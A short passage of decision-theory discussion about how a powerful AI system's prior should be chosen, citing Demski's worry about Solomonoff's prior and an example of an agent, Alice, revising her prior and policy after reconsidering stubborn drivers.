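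Demski has a similar concern about the prior of a powerful AI system. His imaginary critic wouldn't give the system Solomonoff's prior, because the system would then sacrifice good outcomes for the sake of worlds that people don't believe in. The critic would rather give it the prior that people have, but nobody can write that down exactly. Demski concludes that the system should learn which prior is right instead of committing to a guess.

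Macé and colleagues likewise think it plausible that agents should be able to revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. Suppose Alice thinks about how real drivers become stubborn and decides that her universal machine made stubborn drivers far too improbable. Crazy predictors were on her list from the beginning, so she hasn't conceived of a new hypothesis. She can act on her conclusion only by choosing a new prior and a new policy.
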